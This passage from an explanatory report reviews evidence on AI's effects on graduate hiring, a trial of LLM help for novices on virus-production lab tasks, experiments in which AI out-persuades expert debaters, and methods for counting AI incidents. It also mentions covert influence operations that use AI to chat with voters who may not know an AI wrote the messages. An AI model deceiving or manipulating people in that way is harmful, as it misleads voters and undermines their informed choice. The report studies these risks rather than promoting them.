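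Evidence on unemployment among recent graduates mostly points to causes other than AI. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that firms are less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations (Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026)). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. This comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons between occupations, because a general downturn could have raised unemployment in both groups while AI raised it further among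 graduates.

Future data could show whether remote work or AI caused the shortfall in junior hiring. If remote work caused it, junior hiring should recover at firms that call staff back to the office. If AI caused it, the shortfall should grow fastest where firms adopt AI to replace tasks, even if everyone works on site. The Stanford team already sees a hint of the second pattern. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and rose in many where they use it to assist their work. The strongest evidence would come from a large employer that gave AI tools to randomly chosen offices, kept its remote-work rules the same and compared how many junior staff each office hired.

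### An experiment in a biology laboratory

Random assignment makes a direct experiment stronger than the employment studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, on five tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught them the procedures, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

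Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded on all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The AI group did better on growing cells, with 69% success against 55%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When all the tasks were pooled, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

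Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and 12% without it. They badly overestimated how many would succeed, since 27% would have meant about 21 successes with AI and there were only four. Their forecast that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely is still consistent with the results, because with so few successes the 95% interval for the main result runs from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

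The models are also out of date, because participants got GPT-5 only in the trial's later weeks and much stronger models have appeared since. A safety official in late 2026 could use the result as evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks did not translate into laboratory success for novices in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about novices today, and no evidence about trained biologists.

### Experiments on persuasion

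The evidence on persuasion is newer and shows a clearer effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

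AI moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation did. It moved them 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

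The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters'. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words on average and took about a minute and a half. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of relevant information the AI can supply, more than from better rhetoric. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

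The attitude experiments included models ranging from ChatGPT-4o to two from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they are much more current than the biology trial. But they tested persuasion under easier conditions than a campaign faces. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas most voters would ignore a political message, and an opponent may have an AI too. The first experiment measured opinions right after the conversation, when any effect is probably largest. The donation result is stronger on this point because it measured what people did with their money.

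### Incident records

For harms, researchers often have neither surveys nor experiments, so they collect incidents from news stories, court cases and company disclosures. One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and help investigators understand how it happened. Counting cases to measure a trend is much harder. The expected number of records is

$$R = N \times h \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of times people use AI, $h$ is the chance of harm per use, and $q$ is the chance that a harm ends up in the database. For that to happen, someone must notice the harm, trace it to AI and report it, and an editor must then accept the report. If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to cover AI failures, the count quadruples even though AI is no more dangerous per use.

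The errors can also go in the other direction. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to chat with voters. These voters may never learn that an AI wrote the messages, so successful deception tends to go unrecorded. A company that investigates its own failures carefully will also have more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't investigate them.

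Comparing two incident databases gives a rough estimate of the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose that one lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If the two collect independently, the second presumably contains about 30% of all incidents, which makes the total about 500. But editors read the same newspapers and include the same famous cases, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A rate, such as incidents per million uses, would be a better measure of safety. Calculating it would require rules that oblige companies to report every incident above a set severity, and companies would also have to publish the number of uses.

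### Predictions against outcomes

Some earlier predictions now have results to set against them:

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% of US firms would use AI by mid-2025 | Actual use was in line with firms' plans | Borne out |
| AI would have little effect on total employment by now | Employment in the most exposed jobs grew, slightly more slowly than overall | Borne out so far |
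| More exposed occupations would feel AI's effects more | A large gap appeared for workers aged 22–25, but no comparable one for older workers | Partly borne out, cause disputed |
| 27% of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks with AI | 5.2% did | Failed |
| AI would make novices' success 2.25 times as likely | 0.79 times, with a very wide interval | Not settled |
| AI would add 0.66% to productivity over ten years | The period has years to run | Not yet testable |

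The predictions in the table that got a clear answer had a date, a number and a measure that somebody was already collecting. Exposure scores have no date, so a slow year doesn't count against them. The gap among young workers also can't be counted as evidence for them until someone rules out remote work as the explanation.

Predictions that assumed a whole business would speed up as much as one task have mostly been too high. The software company reached its target of twice as many pull requests, but its reviewers became a bottleneck, and across GitHub, releases grew a sixth as much as commits. The evidence is strongest for software, where AI tools are unusually good and records are unusually complete. Other industries may lag further behind, or they may have fewer bottlenecks after the step that AI speeds up.

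The persuasion experiments partly test Cremer and Whittlestone's example about manipulating voters. AI can now out-argue champion debaters in text, but nobody has measured whether it changes votes at the scale of an election. Measuring this would require campaigns to use AI to contact randomly chosen voters, so that researchers could compare turnout or results between areas.

Acemoglu's estimate will be hard to test even after the ten years are over, because the predicted effect is too small to show up in national totals. Data on individual firms are more promising, since economists can compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that adopt it later, as He and colleagues did with developers.
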